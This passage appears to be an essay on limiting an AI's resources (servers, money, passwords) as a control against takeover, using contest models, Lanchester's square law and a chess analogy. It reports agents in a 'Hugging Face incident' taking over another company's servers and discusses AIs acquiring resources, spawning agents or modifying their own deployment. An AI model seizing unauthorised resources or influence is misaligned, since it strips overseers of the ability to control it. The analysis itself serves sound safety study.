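A company can list an AI's resources, such as the servers, bank accounts and passwords it may use, even if nobody can measure how capable the AI is. In every contest model where capability multiplies resources, cutting resources lowers the AI's chances, whether those chances change gradually or jump at a threshold. A tenfold cut offsets a tenfold rise in capability, or about 13 months of growth if capability doubles every four months. Under Lanchester's square law, a tenfold cut in numbers would offset a hundredfold rise, or about 27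 months of growth.

A reader of titotal's chess experiment considered what the real-world equivalent would be of leaving the AI with "a king and three pawns", a position in which people could stop it almost every time. If researchers could find that point, governments might agree never to let a dangerous AI have more. The reader thought the research worthwhile but expected it only to buy time. Researchers would have to locate the threshold in a very complex world, and everyone would then have to respect it even though an AI with more resources is more useful. A single AI above the threshold could still kill everyone, even if people had stopped AIs below it thousands of times.

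The threshold would also change over time, as it has in chess, where programs can now win with fewer pieces than before. A limit on resources therefore still requires some estimate of capability, though a rough estimate may be enough if the limit is strict.

A capable AI may also be able to acquire resources that nobody gave it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident took over another company's servers, and Claude raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. Toh and Jain put the ability to acquire resources, start other agents or modify one's own deployment at the top of their scale of autonomy. Inspectors can look for unauthorised servers and payments, but would find it much harder to measure how many people trust an AI enough to do what it asks.
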